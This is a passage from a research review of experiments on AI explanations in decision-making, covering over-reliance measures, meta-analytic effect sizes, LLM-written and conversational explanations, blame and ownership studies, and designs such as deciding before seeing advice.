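Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how often people follow a system's advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Someone may trust a system because it keeps agreeing with her, even when both are wrong, and someone else may have to use a system she distrusts. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on a system appropriately.

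People can also rely more on a system without making more accurate decisions. Suppose 100 cases each have two possible answers, and a group's first answer differs from the system's in every case. If the system is right in 60 cases, the people are right in the other 40. Their final decision is correct when they follow a right recommendation or reject a wrong one.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
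|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 60) | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 40) | 10 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 40 | 52 |
| Correct final decisions | 30 + 30 = 60 | 36 + 24 = 60 |

With explanations, people follow 52 of the 100 recommendations instead of 40, but they still make 60 correct decisions. They also become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they follow 50% of the right recommendations and 25% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 60% and 40%. If they had followed all 100 recommendations, they would also have made 60 correct decisions.

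Researchers therefore need at least two figures. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, which here rises from 25% to 40%. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject, which falls from 50% to 40%. Many recent studies instead report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the system's right answer, and in the example it rises from 50% to 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the system's is wrong, and it falls from 75% to 60%.

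Accuracy hides this change because it also depends on how good the system is. If the system is right in a share p of the disagreements, and people follow a share a of its right recommendations and a share b of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

In the example, explanations raise a by 10 percentage points and b by 15, and the two effects cancel when p is 0.6. If the system were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the same change in behaviour would raise the number of correct decisions from 55 to 60. A researcher might then report that explanations had improved people's judgment, when people had only become more willing to follow a good system.

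The experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme example. Accuracy did improve, but the researchers acknowledge that they included only cases in which the advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, and nobody can over-rely on the advice.

### The average effect

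Haag's meta-analysis combined 33 studies and expressed each result as a standardized effect, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Explained advice had an effect of 0.09 compared with advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants) and 0.52 compared with no support (interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants).

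In a loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in 100, and an effect of 0.52 about six more. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

Even the effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor reporting of how researchers assigned people to groups. In low-risk studies, adding explanations to advice had an effect of only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true effect might be zero.

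Haag found no reliable difference between kinds of explanation. Compared with advice alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of attributions differed significantly from zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly from one another, so this is no reason to prefer attributions. Users may still have a preference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals higher than LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

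A small average effect might conceal large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag's data show some sign of this, but when Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average hardly changed. A bigger limitation for Susan is that Haag left out rankings, which her tool produces.

### Fluent text and conversation

Most of the studies that Haag pooled used charts, highlighting or examples. Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, which a recruiter is more likely to understand. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prose improves decisions and whether persuasive writing makes them worse.

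The researchers recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 test cases. Some people predicted whether a student would pass a course, and others predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. The advice came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. People saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

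Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the advice significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness, but it levelled off and then fell slightly, perhaps because people found the most extreme texts unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, they found that much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. So even a vendor's plain explanation, without manipulative language, can make people follow bad advice more often.

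Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared three formats for the same explanation. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answers. Some also saw how important each feature was, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or a written description. When the system disagreed with them, the odds of their switching to its answer were about 6.5 times higher with the written description than with no explanation, and about 4.9 times higher with the bar chart. The highlighting had no clear effect. These estimates are imprecise, but the reasons in the explanations can't account for the difference between formats, because all three contained the same information.

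Written descriptions did little to help people without experience of AI distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. When these people disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer in 76.7% of the cases where it was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. People with experience of AI distinguished them better, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of such cases respectively.

Spillner and colleagues also found that people read little of the explanations. In one case, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in the explanation, and 87% of people missed it. People had little reason to read closely, because the case was easy and the system's suggestion matched everyone's first answer. But the result fits a general pattern, since people spent only about half as long on a suggestion when it agreed with them.

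Skipping the explanation when one agrees with the tool is reasonable for someone who only wants the right answer. It is a problem for ownership, because a person and a tool can reach the same answer for different reasons. Susan may want to reject an applicant because he lacks a licence, while the tool ranks him low because of a career break. If she reads explanations only when she disagrees with the ranking, she won't find out that the tool penalises career breaks, and she may later follow it in a case where the break determines the ranking.

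Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in abstract patterns. People answered first alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a text written by a language model.

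| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The system's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence without improving accuracy. If the explanation had given people good reasons to feel surer, they should also have become better at spotting wrong answers, but they did not.

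A conversation might work better than a fixed text, since Susan could ask about whatever puzzled her. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications before and after seeing advice from a system that was right in seven of them. One group got no explanations, and another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Other groups got the same material through a chatbot with fixed menus, a version of that chatbot that also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first answers, or a freely conversing chatbot built on GPT-4.

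| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot using people's own reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but over-reliance increased sharply. When the system was wrong and people had initially been right, they kept their answer 57% of the time on average without an explanation, but only 11% of the time if they could talk to the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot group had not rushed, spending an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how something works better than we do. Asking questions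 and getting fluent answers may strengthen this illusion.

### Doctors and recruiters

Most of these participants were amateurs, but an earlier experiment with clinicians in 13 US states gave reason to doubt that professionals would make better use of explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked the clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which came with a model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of a medical image the model had relied on. With a standard model and explanations, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without help.

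Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of the models. Predictions from these models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the researchers found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The clinicians could have noticed the problem from the explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighted areas showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

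This result counts against explanations more than a small average effect would, because regulators and developers hope that a human who sees bad reasons will reject the advice based on them. The explanations were heat maps, so the result does not rule out that another kind could have helped. A sentence saying "this prediction relies on the patient's bone density" might have been harder to overlook.

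Later evidence on specialists is also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it reviewed. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a system's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Accuracy with the prediction was already so high that a modest further benefit would have been hard to detect, but the experiment gives no positive evidence of one.

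Professionals may also fail to use an explanation because they have stopped checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. The CVs came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' choices with real scores. Recruiters got advice from a perfect, good or weaker system, or no advice, and they knew which. Nobody got explanations, because Dell'Acqua was testing the effect of the advice's quality.

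Recruiters who used the better systems judged applicants less accurately than those who used the weaker one. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Suppose a recruiter gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of checking an application properly, which guarantees that she gets it right. If a tool makes her 90% sure of the answer, following it is worth 0.9 points on average and checking only 0.8, so she follows it and is wrong one time in ten. If a weaker tool leaves her 70% sure, she checks and is always right. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains when checking is imperfect, as it is in practice.

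The model suggests that explanations, though it isn't about them, might make Susan either less or more likely to check. An explanation that only makes her surer gives her less reason to check, just as a better tool would. Cohen and colleagues' participants became surer in this way. But if an explanation reduces the effort of checking from 0.2 points to 0.05, she will check even when she is 90% sure.

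### When explanations helped

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. They noticed that in many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, to check an explained answer to a reading-comprehension question, someone has to read the passage, and by then she could have answered the question herself. It isn't surprising that many people skip the explanation and accept the answer.

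They therefore chose a task in which checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated system. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice, which matched the earlier research. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, especially when they were easy to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand or that accompanied harder tasks.

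So explanations can reduce over-reliance if the task is hard, the explanation makes an answer much easier to check, and being right is worth the effort. This is consistent with most of the experiments in which explanations didn't help. For example, a bar chart of a student's characteristics doesn't make it easier to check a prediction that he will drop out.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask, for instance, what follows from a short argument. People who saw only the system's answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the system itself (60%). This second group followed the system's right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). People who saw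 explanations by human experts were right only 55.5% of the time. Each group had 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text, even if she would not have thought of the argument herself. She can do this whether or not the model used that argument to reach its answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the kind of justification that Muralidharan and Savulescu propose than for faithful explanations of a system. It only partly supports their expectation that people can find mistakes in somebody else's reasoning, because these readers still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

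It is less clear whether higher stakes help. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with a system's advice but no explanations. One group believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus, while the other believed that it was mild and that the bonus was £1.50. Half of this design matched what employers might try with Susan. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often.

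This seems to contradict the maze experiment, in which higher pay reduced over-reliance. But someone in a maze can trace a route and see whether it reaches the exit. Johnson suggests that the creatures were so complex that people struggled to confirm their own judgments and, under pressure, deferred to the system. If that is right, telling Susan how important her decisions are, or punishing her for mistakes, will help only if she can check the tool's advice.

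A recruiter can check some of an algorithm's advice herself. She can look at an application to settle what Baum and colleagues call a disagreement of fact, such as whether the applicant has a licence. But she can't look up whether a career break should count, and none of these experiments measured whether explanations help people decide that.

### Endorsement when there is no answer key

Researchers must decide what counts as a right answer before they can score decisions. Suppose Susan learns from an explanation that her tool deducts points for parental leave, and she overrules it for ten applicants. If managers later give six of them poor ratings, a researcher who treats those ratings as the right answers will record six cases of under-reliance on the tool. Yet all ten decisions may be the ones that best reflect Susan's values and that she could most easily defend.

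For the same reason, Haag's effect of 0.09 is weak evidence that explanations do not help people own their decisions. An explanation might change none of a recruiter's decisions, and so leave her accuracy the same, but let her give reasons for them that she understands and accepts. Hardly any of these experiments would detect this benefit, so it remains possible, but they provide no evidence that it occurs.

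Trust ratings are also a poor measure of endorsement. Someone who discovers that a tool shares her priorities will probably trust it more, but people trust fluent text too. And if an explanation rightly lowered her trust, a researcher who hoped to raise it would see the explanation as a failure.

Some tests of understanding have a similar flaw. He and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own decisions, then scored their understanding by how closely the answers matched SHAP's ranking of the features' influence on the system. People with the GPT-4 chatbot scored worst, which may well be a sign of confusion, given how often they followed wrong advice. But this test would also give a low score to someone who understood the system perfectly, rejected its priorities and so named different features, and a high score to someone who had absorbed its priorities without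 thinking.

To learn whether people respond to the reasons in an explanation, researchers can keep the advice the same and change the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small trial of this method. In ten cases, clinicians saw a recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation, without being told it was faulty. The researchers had randomly shuffled its features and their contributions. If people follow advice as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, the explanation's content can't be what persuades them.

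A test of endorsement would need an explanation that includes a reason the decision-maker rejects. Jabbour and colleagues came close, since a doctor who was thinking about it would hardly accept low bone density as grounds for the diagnosis. The clinicians who saw it highlighted did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Some may have noticed it and followed the advice anyway, like Susan, who signs a deduction on a Friday afternoon although she thinks it is wrong. Others may not have realised what the highlighting meant, and Jabbour commented that developers need to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. A clearer explanation would help only the second group.

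## Experiments on who feels and is held responsible

Suppose Susan follows the tool's advice and rejects the best applicant, and her manager finds out. Researchers have used questionnaires to measure whether people in her position feel responsible, whether colleagues blame them, the vendor or the software, and whether the decision seems, to them or to their colleagues, to have been their own judgment. Blame from others concerns accountability, while seeing a decision as someone's own judgment comes closer to attributability. Hardly any of the experiments test answerability, because they seldom ask the decision-maker to justify the decision.

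### How much a person contributes

People's sense of responsibility could simply reflect how much they contributed. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured a person's contribution as

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's output. Suppose a tool recommends half of all applicants, and Susan accepts half. Her share is 0 if she always follows the tool and 1 if her choices are unrelated to its advice. If she agrees with it on 90% of the applicants it recommends and 90% of the rest, her share is 0.47. At 99% agreement in both groups, it falls to 0.08.

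In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions of people's share of responsibility correlated strongly with both their measured contributions and their own estimates. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

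People seem fairly good at sensing their influence, at least in simple tasks. But this measure has the same limit as the CJEU's test in SCHUFA, because a person can influence a decision without owning it. For example, a recruiter who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would get a share of 1.

### Explanations and responsibility assigned to the system

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an initial answer, saw a system's advice and then made a final decision, without receiving any feedback. Of the 200, 102 saw SHAP feature attributions with the advice, and the other 98 saw the advice alone. The model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make its advice right in only half the tasks.

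Over the twelve tasks, people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to its right one 0.6 times. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the system seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

| Link | Coefficient | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 | Random assignment |
| Perceived transparency → switches to wrong advice, directly | −0.255 | Correlation |
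| Perceived transparency → trust in the system's competence | 0.796 | Correlation |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the system | 0.664 | Correlation |
| Trust → switches to wrong advice | 0.265 | Correlation |
| Responsibility assigned to the system → switches to wrong advice | 0.327 | Correlation |

The direct link is negative, meaning that among people who trusted the system to a similar degree and assigned it similar responsibility, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with more switches to wrong advice. The path through trust is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211, and the path through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. Together they outweigh the direct link, so the overall association between perceived transparency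 and switching to wrong advice is positive, at 0.173. None of the direct links to switches from wrong answers to right ones was statistically significant.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations shift responsibility towards the system and so encourage over-reliance, but their experiment doesn't establish either effect. They randomized only whether people saw explanations, and this had a correlation of 0.100 with the responsibility people assigned to the system and 0.105 with switches to wrong advice. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with 200 people it would have to reach about 0.14.

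Switching answers could also have led people to hold the system more responsible, rather than the reverse. People rated the system's responsibility after finishing the tasks, and someone who had changed several answers on its advice could truthfully say that it had largely determined the outcome. The questionnaire items were about whether the outcome was due to the system and whether the system deserved the credit. A person could agree with both and still hold herself responsible for having followed its advice.

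### Explanations and the feeling that a decision is one's own

*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring ownership. In it, 557 students, mostly studying business, read about decisions such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier. Half got a brief AI recommendation for each decision, and half got the same recommendation with six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students then rated seven statements, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision" and "This decision reflects my values".

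Students who saw the detailed reasons gave slightly lower ratings, 3.73 against 3.84 on a five-point scale. The difference was small (d = −0.19) and statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios reported separately, though it went in the same direction in all six. Answers to a separate question about responsibility at the end did not differ significantly. The effect seemed to reverse among students who scored high on openness to experience, but this may be chance because the researchers compared many subgroups.

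Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes people feel that the system has already done the thinking and left them only to approve the result. If so, which is plausible, a fuller explanation could give a recruiter more information for making a choice while weakening her sense that the choice is hers. But a lower rating is not necessarily a failure, because a student who learned from the bullet points that a recommendation rested on priorities she didn't share would be right to disagree that it reflected her values. The average also combines values with control, authority and personal responsibility, so it can't show which of them changed.

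Consumer research suggests the opposite. In four experiments with 1,080 people, *Transparency Matters* found that more detailed explanations made people more willing to follow recommendations for products and content, mainly by increasing trust and "psychological ownership", the feeling that something is one's own. A film recommendation is very different from a job rejection, though, because the person who follows it also experiences the result. If detailed explanations make people more likely to follow advice by making them feel that they own the choice, sellers benefit whether or not the explanations are true.

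Psychologists have a related concept, the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They can measure it indirectly or by asking people to rate it. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) describes the usual indirect measure, intentional binding. People perceive the interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary, so a shorter estimate of the same interval suggests a stronger sense of agency.

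Automation tends to weaken people's sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes a flight simulator experiment in which Berberian and colleagues found that this sense declined as the level of automation rose. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed using research on joint action between people to work out which explanations a system should give.

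*Aligning Minds and Machines* tested explanations in simulated driving. Automation reduced people's feeling of control, and explanations partly restored it, especially when they combined two kinds of rationale. They helped less when the outcome didn't match an intention people had stated. That limit seems desirable, because if a driver says she wants to turn left and the car turns right, a clear explanation shouldn't make her feel that she chose to turn right.

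The sense of agency is a poor substitute for ownership, because it largely concerns carrying out an action, not deciding on it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes an instinctive sense of agency from a considered judgment, and reports no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands people gave to a computer. Yet someone who orders a computer to delete a file has decided to delete it. Susan may feel no bodily connection with 230 rejection emails that software sends for her, but that doesn't affect whether she endorses them.

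### How observers judge the person who decides

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults who were not legal experts to read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each read one of three versions. In the first, the AI system only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In the second, the system produced a recommendation with a rationale, which the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, the system did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

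| Average rating (1 to 7) | System searched documents | System recommended, with a rationale | System did most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was the reviewer's own | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| The reviewer had control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| The reviewer was responsible | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| The system was responsible | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

As the system did more, readers saw the decision as less the reviewer's own and held the reviewer less responsible. In the middle version, which is the most relevant to Susan, the reviewer had a rationale and could reject the recommendation, but still scored about a point lower on ownership and responsibility than a reviewer who used the system only to find documents.

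The rationale may not have caused any of this difference, because Liu and Li did not vary it separately from what the system did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene. To measure its effect, they would have needed two versions that differed only in whether the reviewer received a rationale.

Liu and Li also warn that their questions repeated much of what the stories had told readers. A reader told that the reviewer only checked for procedural errors will naturally deny that the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgment. The high correlation between ownership and control ratings (0.81) may likewise reflect readers' understanding of the story, and it can't establish that a sense of ownership causes people to assign responsibility.

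*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments on blame, with 780 people in total. In their scenario, an AI system in a hospital wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated how responsible they held the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's control: the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running.

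Participants judged the nurse about the same whether she authorised every decision or only supervised. Removing her from the process changed her rating greatly, changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board less, and hardly changed the system's. The difference between authorising and supervising matters a good deal for ownership, because a nurse who must authorise each classification has an occasion to consider it, while one who only supervises may never have thought about the patient concerned.

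The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires somebody to understand it. When the system failed these conditions, participants put more blame on the IT staff and the board, but there was no significant difference in how much they blamed the nurse. They weren't necessarily wrong to judge her the same way, since the person who understands the system need not be the nurse. Still, the result suggests that improving a system's design may do little to protect its operator from blame.

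The kind of adviser seems to matter less than the operator's role. In an experiment on selfish and generous choices, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when the decision-maker had followed the advice. For selfish choices, the average scores were 37.8 for the human and 35.7 for the AI, a tiny gap relative to the variation in answers. When the decision-maker had defied the advice, there was no significant difference. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people play a game in which they decided jointly with a human or a machine how to divide money, and found that the type of partner did not affect how responsible or guilty people felt.

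### Whether explanations draw blame to the system

Baum and colleagues argued that explanations would help people hold the right human responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations might make this harder. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind their attitudes and conduct. A system that produces an explanation appears to have reasons. People may therefore treat it as an intentional agent, answerable for its decision, and blame it when the reasons are bad. The responsibility of the humans who built it would then be harder to see, and a company could encourage the mistake by emphasising the system's role.

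People might also blame the person affected by the decision. A counterfactual explanation can make it look as if a loan applicant had control over the outcome, even though someone refused for lack of collateral may have no way of getting any. Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can read, because these keep attention on the developers' choices.

The argument depends on how people react, and a later experiment counts against part of it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) gave 209 people a story in which an AI system rejects Taylor for a job as a software developer. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience didn't significantly change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company using it. The sexist explanation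 increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system.

In a second study, 406 people judged a case in which a hospital's system gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. A sexist explanation again most clearly increased blame for the developer. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the woman died. This time, people blamed the system slightly more when the explanation was sexist than when it was innocuous.

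So an explanation can lead people to blame the humans behind a system if it reveals something they object to, but otherwise it seems to leave blame unchanged. However, the first study had only about 70 people per version, so it could have missed a small shift of blame towards the system. The system also rejected Taylor by itself, with no recruiter like Susan to share the blame.

How an AI is presented may matter more than whether it gives reasons. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* compared a plain description of an AI with one that named it Tony and described it as aware of its situation, able to make intentional decisions and fond of playing the guitar. People blamed the AI more when it was described as having a mind. A chatty first-person explanation might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test one.

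It is harder to establish whether this reduces the responsibility assigned to humans. Participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five agents, so any extra share for Tony came from the other four. Liu and Li used separate scales, and the system's responsibility rose by 2.77 points while the reviewer's fell by only 1.69. But Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that more blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether that agent was a human or a machine.

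### What these measures say about ownership

Blame from observers is the weakest evidence of ownership because it depends on a person's role and how badly things turned out, neither of which shows what she valued. If the rejected applicant sues, Susan's colleagues may blame her more, but the lawsuit doesn't make the rejection any more her own judgment. Blame is relevant to accountability, but observers can blame a nurse who could not have known better or fail to blame a board that bought a bad system.

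Susan's own feelings are better evidence, since she knows more about what she was thinking. But as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out, people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central causal role. A conscientious recruiter may feel guilty about a ranking she could not have understood, while another may feel nothing in particular after rejecting 230 people by standards she has held for years.

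Asking people whether a decision reflects their values comes closest to what Zeiser means by ownership, but their answers are informative only if they know which values shaped the decision. An experiment could test this question by first asking recruiters how much a career break should count, then showing some of them an explanation that matches their view and others one that conflicts with it. If both groups said equally often that the recommendation reflected their values, the question would be measuring something other than endorsement.

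Feeling responsible may still help people take ownership of a decision. Matschak and colleagues cite a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which suggests that people think more carefully about their judgments when they expect to defend them. But the feeling alone may not be enough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Johnson's experiment on high stakes suggested that a recruiter who feels responsible also needs a way to check the ranking.

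## Experiments on designs that leave more of the reasoning to the human

A recruiter is more likely to check a ranking effectively if she considers the applications before seeing it. Several designs therefore change what the system contributes, or when, so that the user does more of the reasoning. Suppose Susan is deciding whether to interview Daniel, who has seven years' experience, a two-year career break and a good score on a skills test. Her tool would advise her to reject him, mainly because of the break. Normally she would see that advice and an explanation before opening his application.

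### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest change is to have Susan decide before she sees the tool's advice. She reads Daniel's application and records her decision and her main reason for it. She then sees the advice and keeps or changes her decision.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed the results of 218. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's choices. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteers answers but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence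 showed a lack of engagement.

One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another saw it first. The odds of a right answer were 1.91 times as high in the group that answered first when the advice was misleading, and 0.82 times as high when it was good. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval (0.60 to 1.13) does not rule out a real loss.

Whether it is worthwhile to have people decide before seeing the advice depends on how often the tool is wrong. If people who saw the advice first got half their answers right, whether the advice was good or bad, these estimates would mean that deciding first raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the advice was bad and lowered it by about 5 when it was good. Deciding first would then produce more right answers only if more than about a quarter of the advice was bad, and in Yan's experiment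 half of it was.

Susan's first decision is useful on its own because she can explain it without mentioning the tool, as Buijsman recommends for final decisions. But she may then move towards the tool's advice without having a reason to. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave roughly equal weight to their own earlier estimates and a system's figures, so someone who first said 40% and then saw 60% would end up near 50%. They did this whether the advice made their estimates better or worse. A pathologist who averages the two figures can say where each came from, but may have no reason to think 50% is right.

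In another version, Susan writes out her reasoning about Daniel and the tool comments on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared this design with direct recommendations in a task about choosing investments. Some participants felt that the recommendations excluded them from the decision. Others preferred them because "it's more convenient to just press the button and get a result". Susan's employer might also prefer recommendations, since it presumably bought the tool so that she wouldn't have to form her own view of 250 people.

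### Having to wait, ask or answer a question

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that discourage people from accepting advice quickly. Susan might instead have to click a button to see the tool's advice on Daniel, or wait for it to appear while she reads his application.

The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to replace:

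| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, and it left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that people got about 67% of the questions with correct advice right with forcing and 72% without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

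People found the system more complex with forcing. Those who trusted a system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when its advice was wrong, so an employer who asks recruiters which design they like could choose a bad one. When the advice was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to get the whole answer right, including the replacement (11% with forcing, 2% without). Among people who enjoy it less, the difference was small and not significant (6% against 3%).

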